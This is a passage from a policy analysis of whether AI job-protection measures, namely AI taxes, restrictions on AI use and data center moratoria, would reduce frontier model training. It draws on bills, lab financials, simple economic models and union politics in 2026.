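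Other tax designs would affect training very differently. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 paper, defines a token tax as a surcharge on inference at the point of sale, which excludes training. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. Taken literally, that would include training, and the tax's effect would depend on the size of the unit. At a tenth of a cent per 10 kilobytes, the tax on the training run above would be about $8 million. At a tenth of a cent per token, it would be $20 billion, and hardly anyone would train a frontier model in a place that charged that much. A legislature could therefore limit training by mistake if it miscalculated the rate,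 although companies would notice the error long before the vote.

A per-unit tax also takes a larger share of the price as tokens get cheaper, while a tax on their value stays proportional. To collect either tax, the government would need reliable records of what happens in data centers. The *Position* paper lists as an advantage of a token tax that existing tools for governing compute could enforce it. Officials who learned to audit inference for tax purposes would be better prepared to enforce a training limit later.

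Taxes on data centers don't distinguish between training and use. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes Wyden's plan to tax the gross receipts of data center operators, with displaced workers as a priority for the money. If the laboratory in the example rented its chips from such an operator, each percentage point of tax could add as much as $1.4 million to the $140 million bill. Wyden would also end bonus depreciation for data centers, which lets their owners deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. Rep. Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that large data centers use, though mostly for purposes other than helping workers. The tax on the same run would be about $1 million if each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts. These amounts are small for a company that can afford the run,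 but they show that a fund for displaced workers can lead to a tax on training even when its sponsors don't have training in mind.

Economists who dislike such taxes say little about training. Leddy reports that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings told lawmakers that a tax specifically on AI would slow its adoption and might raise too little to help much with the national debt. They would prefer a broader reform of capital taxes. Casar's starting rates would also have only a slight effect on adoption. The Tax Foundation warns that taxing American data centers could send investment abroad, in which case some training might move rather than stop.

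A fund that depends on AI companies could also make a training limit harder to pass. Kelly's bill would depend on those firms earning high profits, as Roll Call points out, and Casar's grants would go to states, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and unions. All of them would risk losing money if the industry shrank. American states have a similar stake in cigarette makers, which pay them every year under a 1998 settlement. When a judge ordered Philip Morris in 2003 to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, attorneys general from many states asked for a smaller bond because a bankruptcy would have interrupted the payments.

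### What a list of job bills leaves out

The table supports premise 3 less than its column of "None" suggests, because of how the measures were selected. GovAI looked for bills that explicitly aim to assess or address AI's effects on the labor market, and most of the other entries are there for a similar reason. A search for bills about jobs will mostly find bills about employers, benefits and retraining. It would probably miss a bill that limited training for several reasons, with job loss only one of them.

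Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill for an AI sovereign wealth fund would give the government half the stock of large AI companies. Sanders told reporters that the fund's board members could work to stop decisions that might lead to widespread job loss, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public shareholder with half the votes could perhaps block a training run even if no law mentioned training. A search for laws on AI and jobs would miss this bill, the moratorium on data centers that Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want, and the broader AI safety bills.

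What the bills would do also depends on the period examined. GovAI's set of six bills ends in mid-March 2026, and those bills would have the government collect data, conduct research and provide education. Sanders, Wyden, Casar, Salinas and Kelly made their proposals between June and October, and all of these would take money from AI companies or data centers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) still found that many recent bills focused on worker training programs, but the newer ideas for funding such help focus less on the workplace and more on the companies that build AI. This is some evidence against premise 2, though taxing a company is very different from ordering it to stop training AI.

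Ramzanali's list provides a partial check because it includes taxes on AI whatever their purpose. Of its 34 taxes, only four fall on employers who automate, such as a tax on layoffs. Twelve fall on data centers or chips and three on data, all of which laboratories need for training. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* also mentions proposals to tax the computing power used to build models. A list compiled by policy instrument therefore includes many more measures that apply to the early stages of AI development than one compiled by concern for jobs. All of these taxes leave training lawful, but almost any tax would do so.

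A fairer test of premise 3 would be to collect every state or federal bill that would limit AI training, then read the sponsors' speeches and the letters of support to see how many give jobs as a reason and whether any unions signed the letters.

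## Whether limits on use shrink training budgets

A law that keeps AI out of claims handling takes away some of the revenue that pays for training, even if the law never mentions training. Laboratories train models because they expect to earn more than the training costs, and the researchers Sterri and Skjelbred also argue that AI development needs a business case. A broad enough restriction on use could therefore act as a limit on training. Premise 4 is that the measures people demand to protect jobs won't reduce training much in this way. Whether that is right depends partly on how a company sets its training budget, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate.

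### A run of fixed size

A laboratory is considering a training run that costs 10. The uses that a government might restrict would earn 12, after the cost of serving customers. Other uses and other countries would earn 4, and the model is worth 2 to the laboratory's own staff. The run is worth 18 in total, so the laboratory goes ahead. If restrictions then remove a fraction r of the 12, the laboratory is left with:

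surplus = 12(1 − r) + 4 + 2 − 10 = 8 − 12r

The surplus reaches zero when r is two-thirds. Up to that point, the laboratory earns less but trains the same model. A tax has the same effect. One like Casar's, which starts at 3 percent of revenue, would reduce a surplus of 8 by less than 1.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on the other numbers. If foreign governments copied the restrictions and the 4 was lost as well, the run would stop being profitable once a third of the 12 was gone.

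### A run of any size

Laboratories can also train a smaller model. Let C be the amount spent on training, and let the resulting revenue be a·C^b. Here a stands for the size of the market, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, for how strongly revenue responds to training. If b is 0.5, a company has to spend four times as much to double its revenue. Profit is a·C^b − C, and it is highest when one more dollar of training brings in exactly one more dollar of revenue:

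a·b·C^(b−1) = 1, so C = (ab)^(1/(1−b))

With b = 0.5 and a = 20, the company spends 100 on training and earns 200. If a use restriction shrinks the market by 25 percent, a falls to 15 and the best C falls to 56.25, a 44 percent cut in training. The cut would be 30 percent if b were 0.2 and 76 percent if b were 0.8, but it is always larger than the 25 percent loss in the market.

In the fixed-size example, a 25 percent loss would be 4.5 out of 18, and the run would go ahead unchanged. The examples give different results because a company with only one possible run considers whether the whole run pays for itself, while a company that can adjust the size considers whether the last dollar does. Before the limits, the last dollar only just pays for itself, so any loss of revenue makes it a bad investment.

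The company might not make the 44 percent cut, though. If it kept spending 100 despite the restriction, it would earn 150, for a profit of 50. Cutting spending to 56.25 would raise the profit only to 56.25. A company that expected to lose more than 6.25 by falling behind a competitor would keep the larger training run.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn and spend

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its figures below come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, R&D World, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) and Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they come from press reports and its own forecasts, as given by Sacra, The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* and The Decoder's *OpenAI adds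 $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Developing models | $9.7 billion on research and development, first half of 2026 | $32 billion planned for training, 2026 |
| Serving customers | Less than a third of $8.9 billion in compute, first half of 2026 | $14.1 billion projected for inference, 2026 |
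| Outside capital | $81.3 billion raised in November 2026 | $278 billion more going out than coming in, projected for 2026–2030 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both spend far more on developing models than on running them for customers, but they fund it differently. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and according to TechSpot, its $19.2 billion of research and development alone exceeded its revenue. Its planned training spending for 2026 also exceeds a full year of revenue at the second quarter's rate, so investors have to cover the rest.

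Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho describe in *Can AI companies become profitable?* how Sam Altman and Dario Amodei explain their companies' losses: each model earns enough to cover its own development, but the company is already paying for a bigger one. If that is right, restricting use reduces both what the current model earns and what investors expect the next one to earn. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describing the same loop approvingly: "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

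### Which example fits better

In the adjustable example, the best level of training spending always equals b times revenue, so it should be possible to work out b from a company's accounts. Anthropic's research and development came to about 60 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. With b at 0.6, losing a quarter of the market would cut training by about half. But a company growing this fast spends for next year's customers. If revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the $17 billion of the third, the first half's spending will equal 29 percent of the second half's revenue. With b at 0.29, the cut would be about a third. OpenAI's figures for 2025 imply that b is well above 1, which the formula doesn't allow, probably because OpenAI is betting on a far larger market than the one it has.

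Whether revenue responds smoothly to training is a separate question. Anthropic sells Sonnet 5.5 at a fifth of the price of Fable 5.1, so less capable models do find buyers. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 also suggest that a company can survive falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models had slipped relative to OpenAI's around that time, yet its revenue still grew by 47 percent. That was a sharp drop from 144 percent the quarter before, but customers didn't leave en masse. This favors the adjustable example. OpenAI has also raised its forecasts of revenue and spending together, which points the same way, although it may expect more revenue because it plans to spend more.

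The best evidence would come from a laboratory that suddenly lost a market while its rivals kept theirs. A similar case arose in February 2026, when President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. But Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, which would have hidden almost any effect of the order, so the case is useless as a test.

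That growth also makes the current tax proposals look small. Three percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is about $509 million. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimates its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that voluntarily gives up that much to compete is unlikely to cancel a training run over a tax of similar size.

### Spare chips

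A use restriction might at first increase training. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, and recently there haven't been enough. OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice in 2025, when demand exceeded its expectations, and Anthropic spent $5 billion on higher-cost short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. If insurers had to stop using AI, some of the chips serving them could go to researchers.

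The laboratories would often be paying for those chips anyway. SpaceX, which acquired the AI laboratory xAI in February, discloses in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) multi-year cloud contracts that it can't cancel and must pay for whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases as of its November filing, with roughly half due before 2031. In the fixed-size example, a laboratory that already owed 7 of the 10 would weigh only the remaining 3 against the model's value. Even if the government banned all the restricted uses, the model would still be worth 6, so the laboratory would go ahead.

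A company under a use restriction can keep training only as long as it can pay its bills. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly while some of its compute contracts require minimum payments regardless, and that if it missed certain payments, it could default on other contracts and lose access to computing. About 79 percent of its revenue depends on how much customers use its products, so a ban would reduce income almost at once. A use restriction could therefore leave training untouched for a few years and then end it abruptly.

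### What companies tell investors

SpaceX's prospectus contains the clearest statement by an AI company that limits on use could affect development. The company told investors that if people came to see AI as very disruptive to society, this could lead to social unrest or to "governmental or regulatory restrictions or prohibitions" on its use. Either could harm the company's ability to "develop, deploy or commercialize" AI, according to the passage quoted in Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. SpaceX doesn't explain how limits on use would hinder development, but the obvious way is by reducing revenue.

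One sentence in a prospectus is weak evidence of what worries a company. Wang (2026) points out that American securities law requires companies to list their risks, and that the list also protects them from later lawsuits. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include risks that nobody at the company worries about. SpaceX has also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into xAI's sexually abusive imagery, and MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the European, Californian and New York AI laws as risks. Anthropic gave 94 pages to risks, and public anger over lost jobs is not among the five that Nolan (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

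Investors have noticed the issue but haven't acted on it. Morgan Stanley strategists told clients that job loss was one of two main concerns in recent meetings about opposition to AI, but Axios found that investors were still investing heavily. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion about two weeks after the Democrats' election victories. On the first day of trading, investors briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They evidently didn't expect the new Congress to take away most of the company's market.

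### Sales that survive a restriction

Many limits on use would hardly reduce AI sales. Under California's health insurance rule, for example, an insurer can still run AI on every claim. Suppose a law made the insurer in the earlier example keep half of its $10 million staff. The insurer would still save nearly $5 million and might still buy the same $300,000 of AI. At that price, a government can protect a lot of jobs before employers stop buying AI. An outright ban, however, would cost the AI company the whole $300,000.

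Much AI use, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe, puts nobody out of work, or at least not in a way that a union could bargain over. According to Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), OpenAI gets a little more than half its revenue from businesses, while Anthropic gets about 80 percent. Companies balking at their AI bills would also hurt Anthropic more than laboratories with more consumers, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Even so, one of Anthropic's most important products writes software, and none of the rules or contracts in the table of job-protection measures would stop a company from using it.

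Foreign sales can help offset lost business only if foreign governments don't restrict AI use too. Demand from the American government is no more dependable. Spy agencies and the military have large budgets and would probably be exempt from most job-protection rules. But Trump cut Anthropic off after it refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A laboratory that relied on federal contracts to replace lost business could lose them in a similar dispute.

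Rivalry is probably more important than any of these. Sacra reports that many businesses use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for the task. If only one laboratory trained a smaller model, it would lose customers to the others, so it might well give up the extra 6.25 of profit in the adjustable example. But rivalry doesn't remove the effect if the restriction applies to every laboratory. In the Tullock contest, the standard economic model of a contest, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize trying to win it. If the prize shrinks by 25 percent, their spending also falls by 25 percent, which is less than 44 percent but still substantial.

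### Models kept in-house

A laboratory can avoid most use restrictions by not selling the model. Neither a ban on AI in claims handling nor a tax on sales applies to its own researchers' use of the model. In the fixed-size example, internal use is worth only 2. If it were worth 6, the laboratory would break even with all the restricted uses banned.

The real figure is probably rising. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research". By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. An AI company could also sell what its models make instead of access to them. Anthropic has an internal life-sciences laboratory, where about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching biological data in September and helped identify an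 enzyme system. They used 210 million tokens, which would cost at most $10,500 at the list price of Anthropic's most expensive general model. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed any significant revenue from such work.

Internal use doesn't bring in revenue by itself, however. A model that speeds up research earns money only when that research produces something the laboratory can sell, such as a better model, or a drug or chip design that may take years to reach the market. Until then the laboratory needs savings, a rich parent company or patient investors. Keeping models in-house would therefore let a laboratory get around a narrow restriction easily, but it would help against a broad one only if investors believed that the restriction would end or that the laboratory could earn money some other way.

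### Investors who expect AI to replace labor

Investors are paying for revenue that doesn't exist yet. Rolfes estimated in June that Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, five to seven times its third-quarter rate, to justify a valuation of $965 billion. Its shares have since traded at more than twice that valuation. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) found that SpaceX's target valuation also rested more on expected growth than on its existing business. A law restricting AI in offices from 2028 could immediately halve the price investors would pay for new shares in either company, even though its current revenue would be unaffected. The company would then have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same money.

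It is hard to tell how much of that expected revenue would come from replacing people. If Anthropic charged three cents for each dollar of labor it replaced, $345 billion in revenue would require replacing $11.5 trillion of labor a year, close to the total wages American employers pay. Anthropic can't plausibly replace that much by 2030, so its investors must expect it to charge much more for each job it replaces, to sell widely abroad, or to find many uses that replace no one. A use restriction would badly damage the plan to charge more per job but have little effect on revenue from uses that replace no one.

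No proposal now in Congress would remove close to a quarter of the laboratories' market, so premise 4 holds for now. It would probably fail if Congress banned AI from most office work, and OpenAI would run into financial trouble first, because it needs new money every year until the end of the decade. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. Its share sale then added $81.3 billion in cash. Google could keep paying for training from its advertising profits.

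## Data center moratoria as a limit on compute

A data center moratorium could slow training without mentioning models, because even a well-funded laboratory needs somewhere to run its chips. This makes moratoria the most obvious threat to premise 5, that nothing else in the same politics would limit training. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts more than 300 temporary or permanent local halts since 2023, most of them in 2026. Whether these halts threaten premise 5 depends on how much they have to do with jobs and whether they leave laboratories short of compute.

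### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, explicitly connects data centers to jobs. It opens with ten warnings and plans from business leaders and scientists, six of which concern machines taking over human work. Ford's chief executive, for example, predicted that AI would eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. The bill also quotes a 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call to prohibit superintelligence. But its sponsors chose to stop data center construction, while another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would ban development directly.

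The halt would apply to any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term the bill doesn't define. Whatever its stated purpose, a site would also count if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and can either supply 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid, as AI data centers usually can.

Under the moratorium, no data center construction or upgrade could "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. Because the definition of a data center includes its server racks, a laboratory probably couldn't put faster chips into a finished site, but it could keep training models on the chips it already had.

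The halt would last until Congress passed laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government approves AI products before release. This is licensing of release, not of training.
- Workers benefit from AI's economic gains, including through policies "to prevent job displacement", and the public gets a share of the companies' wealth.
- New data centers create union jobs, take no subsidies, and neither raise electricity bills nor harm the environment. Affected communities can reject them.

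One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

None of these conditions limits training, so once Congress had met them, companies could build again and train larger models. The condition about jobs is also vague. If it is read strictly, no law could satisfy it, because some employer would always find a way to replace somebody, and the moratorium would never end. A retraining program might be enough under a looser reading. The bill doesn't say which official decides whether the condition has been met, so in practice Congress would decide by voting on whether to end the moratorium.

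The bill would give supporters of job protection leverage over AI companies by restricting compute. At present, people who want a law against displacement have to get it through both houses and past the president, while AI companies only have to block it. Under the moratorium, the companies would need a new law, and supporters of job protection could withhold their votes until it contained what they wanted. Their leverage would depend on keeping those votes, since a later Congress could end the moratorium without protecting any jobs. Compute would start growing again if the companies agreed to terms, and a laboratory that needed chips badly enough might willingly support generous unemployment benefits to get them.

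The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would at first apply worldwide.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, called it highly unlikely to pass the Senate. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new version would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

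### What states and cities have halted

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. Projects that need only local permits may still be able to go ahead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), although newspapers called the order a statewide moratorium. According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order also exempts applications the agency had already judged complete and data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

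New York's legislature passed a stricter measure in June, a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It exempts projects that start construction before the law takes effect, according to Mintz's *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor’s Signature* (2026). Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that Hochul would veto the bill by the end of the year. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached her desk on December 2.

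Texas may matter more, because companies want to build so much there. Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted data centers, halted approvals for new ones in early August and later said the companies had "dug their own grave" (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month statewide halt after legislators refused to exempt one project in the town of Jay (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). Moratoria introduced in other states vary widely in strictness. A Virginia bill would apply to data centers of 1 megawatt or more, and a Vermont bill to those of 100 megawatts or more (Rockefeller Institute, *Updates on the Cloud*).

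Most restrictions in force are local. By August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported. In California alone, officials had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans between June and late October, according to CalMatters' *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026). Voters like them too. Of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers that Americans had voted on by November 4, 46 went in favor of tighter controls, according to Ballotpedia figures in Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Greenwood describes four cities that have recently acted:

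| City | Measure | Official reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Boise, Idaho | Moratorium on "mega data centers" from November 10, 2026 | Electricity, water, land, noise, heat, emissions |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | No rezoning or building permits for data centers until June 30, 2027 | Time to consider regulations and land use |
| Memphis, Tennessee | 135-day pause, passed October 20, 2026 | Electricity, water, traffic, noise, air quality and other local effects |
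| Marshalltown, Iowa | Four-month pause on applications, adopted in August 2026 | Electricity, water, noise, public safety and other local effects |

### Electricity bills and job losses as motives

None of the four cities mentioned jobs lost to AI. Nor did Hochul, who spoke of utility bills, natural resources and uncertainty, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026). The state study she ordered will cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. The stricter bill includes "labor protections", according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, but these concern the development of data centers, so they would help the people who build them rather than the claims handlers whom AI might replace.

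Official reasons are a poor guide to what residents feel, though, because a city usually has to justify a zoning decision by its local effects. An insurer's plans for its claims staff in another state would not qualify. Boise had no applications for a mega data center when it banned them, so its residents can't have been reacting to noise from a particular project, and some of them may dislike AI itself.

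Polls show that opposition to data centers has grown quickly, but they show little about why. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centers rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in July in surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, and that a Heatmap Pro poll in August put it at 75 percent. Noor describes a February poll that comes closest to measuring motives. It gave people a series of paired issues related to data centers and asked which issue in each pair was more concerning. People chose utility costs in 64 percent of the pairs that included it and energy consumption in 59 percent. Noor doesn't list the issues chosen less often, so it is unclear whether job losses were among them.

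In an Ohio poll, 67 percent of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18 percent a favorable one, but Nichols reports that the numbers reversed when respondents heard pledges that data centers would keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. None of the pledges was that AI wouldn't replace workers, which suggests that fear of displacement wasn't behind most of the opposition. But the poll came from a coalition that wants data centers built, and voters who like such promises in a survey may not believe them when a developer makes them.

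Some campaigners do cite job losses. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported New York's bill, complained that data centers "threaten our jobs", use water, pollute the air and raise electricity bills. But the national campaign began mainly with environmental concerns. In December 2025 more than 200 groups led by Food and Water Watch asked Congress for a moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate, and Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. When the federal bill came out in March, Ocasio-Cortez told reporters that AI had caused over 54,000 layoffs in 2025.

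Anger over jobs could still decide a close vote even if few people share it. In Memphis, an 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie before the council passed a shorter one by 7 to 5. One more vote from a member worried about AI and jobs could have made the moratorium four times as long.

People who mainly want lower electricity bills are easier to satisfy than people who fear for their jobs. A developer can pay for its own power plant, use less water and put up a sound barrier, and still train whatever it likes. In March the Trump administration had technology executives pledge to protect Americans from rate increases caused by their data centers. Critics called the pledges unenforceable, but a state could write similar terms into a permit.

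### Electricians and nurses

Some of the strongest opponents of moratoria are workers trying to protect their jobs. Electricians earn money from a data center before anyone trains a model in it, and long before such a model could replace a claims handler. Bomey quotes Arthur Wheaton, who directs labor studies at Cornell's Buffalo center, on why unions won't agree: "One loses, the other might gain."

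In September 2026, unions representing electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, insulators and iron workers joined OpenAI, SoftBank, Blackstone and the Blackstone-owned data center operator QTS in a new group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. The group hopes to head off moratoria by agreeing on standards with state and local officials in 2027, starting in seven states that include Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In May, the electricians' union had urged its members to lobby Congress against any ban. Some construction unions are threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centers, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

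Construction unions have a lot of work to lose from data center moratoria. Jacobin reports that spending on data center construction has more than quadrupled since 2020 and now makes up 2.3 percent of American construction spending. An industry survey estimates that about a third of that work is unionized, three times the rate in construction as a whole.

Unions representing nurses, professors and flight attendants support the Sanders bill, according to The Real News Network. Their members don't build data centers, so a moratorium would do them little harm. The Teamsters want limits on the use of AI in vehicles. The AFL-CIO has members on both sides, and its June convention produced a compromise. Delegates acknowledged AI's threat to workers but endorsed "responsible data center growth" with union labor, according to Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers*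 (2026). As long as the federation holds that position, a moratorium campaign can't count on organized labor's money and volunteers, which supports premise 5.

Stephen Lerner, the veteran organizer who wrote the Portside article, thinks the building unions are misjudging their interests. About 80 percent of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, and 11 percent of building trades workers do now. Lerner blames this partly on the unions' habit of sending members to a few large, well-paid projects while nonunion contractors take everything else. He argues that building Washington's Metro had this effect in the 1970s and 1980s, and that data centers could do the same before the boom ends. Even an electrician who agrees has little reason to turn down the work today.

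Jacobin instead replies that construction unions are well placed to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits from AI companies. The unions have leverage because a laboratory loses money every week that expensive chips sit unused for lack of a building. In a report by Spotlight PA (2026), Rob Bair, who leads Pennsylvania's building trades council, likewise recommends that communities bargain rather than give "a blunt 'no'".

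So far, construction unions have mainly bargained for their own members. OpenAI has agreed to support the recruitment and training of apprentices, according to NABTU, the building trades' federation. In April NABTU signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a large data center campus in Michigan, where about 700 union members were working by August. If electricians demanded that AI companies also protect claims handlers, they would risk these jobs for people who belong to another union or to none. Nonunion contractors already do about two-thirds of the work and would gladly do more.

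If the builders won such a promise, they would finish the data center and the laboratory would train its next model there. The Sanders bill has the same drawback for anyone who wants to limit training, since in both cases workers would gain protection by letting compute grow.

### A laboratory with no new chips

Suppose a moratorium limits a laboratory to 100 units of compute, and the laboratory uses 40 for training and 60 to serve customers. If it moves 20 units from customers to training, training compute rises by half without any new chips, while compute for customers falls by a third.

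The laboratory can't repeat this for long. Suppose its compute would otherwise have doubled every year, with 40 percent always going to training:

| Training compute | No moratorium | Moratorium, 40% share | Moratorium, 60% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After one year | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| After two years | 160 | 40 | 60 |

The switch keeps training ahead of the original plan for about seven months. With yearly doubling, the formula is:

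years ahead = log₂(new training share ÷ old training share)

If a moratorium held a laboratory's total compute fixed when it would otherwise have doubled every year, the laboratory could still increase training for a while by serving fewer customers. Raising training's share of compute from 40 to 60 percent would keep training compute above its no-moratorium level for log₂(1.5) years, or about 7 months. Turning away every customer and using everything for training would extend that to log₂(2.5) years, or about 16 months. A moratorium could therefore increase training at first and still reduce it sharply two years later.

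Real laboratories may have less compute to move from serving customers to research. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving customers, so even if its researchers got all of that capacity, their compute would grow by at most half. Researchers could also find ways to train a better model with the same compute, so models would keep improving under a moratorium, though probably more slowly.

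Revenue from customers funds training, so a laboratory that turns customers away loses money it could spend on training. But if every laboratory faced the same shortage of compute, prices would rise, and selling 40 units at one and a half times the old price brings in as much as selling 60 at the old price. An insurer that now pays about three cents for AI in place of each dollar of labor would pay four and a half cents, which would give it little reason to cut back. Someone who uses AI to plan a vacation might stop. A moratorium could therefore end uses that threaten nobody's job before it protected any claims handlers' jobs.

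A data center moratorium would eventually save some jobs. A fixed number of chips can do only so much work, so once employers had bought all the available capacity, AI couldn't take over more jobs until the chips or software became more efficient. People whose jobs AI already does would gain the least, as with a training freeze.

### Smaller sites, other places and delays

States have set their size limits to protect the grid, and a site below them can still train a powerful model. A data center just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could run about 35,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At 40 percent of full speed, the chips would take under three months to complete 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. A 20-megawatt site would take about seven months. The largest training runs need much more computation,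 but a laboratory could serve its customers from small new sites and keep its large existing ones for training.

Existing sites can also gain computing power. Hochul's order covers construction and expansion, but an owner who replaces old chips with faster ones in the same building, using the same electricity, may not need any of the permits she paused. The Sanders bill would probably prevent this because it bans upgrades.

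Developers can also go elsewhere in the United States. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans are in metropolitan areas, although more new data centers are going to rural ones. Training suits remote places because no customer is waiting for an answer. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that local moratoria often did not cover the project's site, permit or timeline. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that about 21 gigawatts of data centers are planned in areas with moratoria, but only three projects, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to face delays. Even if all the delayed capacity had been due in 2027, it would amount to only 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online that year.

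The SemiAnalysis figure suggests that local moratoria have barely limited training so far. It is a better guide to premise 5 than Data Center Watch's older count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. That count looks much worse for the industry, but a project blocked in one county can go ahead in the next, in which case laboratories lose time but not compute. The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out the Texas pause, however, and a long halt there could change this conclusion.

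A national moratorium that covered only construction would send developers abroad. An American laboratory could train a model in Canada or the United Arab Emirates and serve American customers over the internet. The export ban in the Sanders bill is meant to prevent this, and it also covers transfers of chips within a foreign country. But foreign data centers that already had American chips could keep using them, and Chinese laboratories could train on Chinese chips.

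A halt to new projects takes time to cause a shortage of compute. A data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so compute would keep growing for a year or more as builders finished projects already underway. If New York's pause lasts a year, the missing data centers will mostly be ones that would have opened between mid-2027 and the end of 2028. The Sanders bill would cause a shortage much sooner because it would also stop work in progress.

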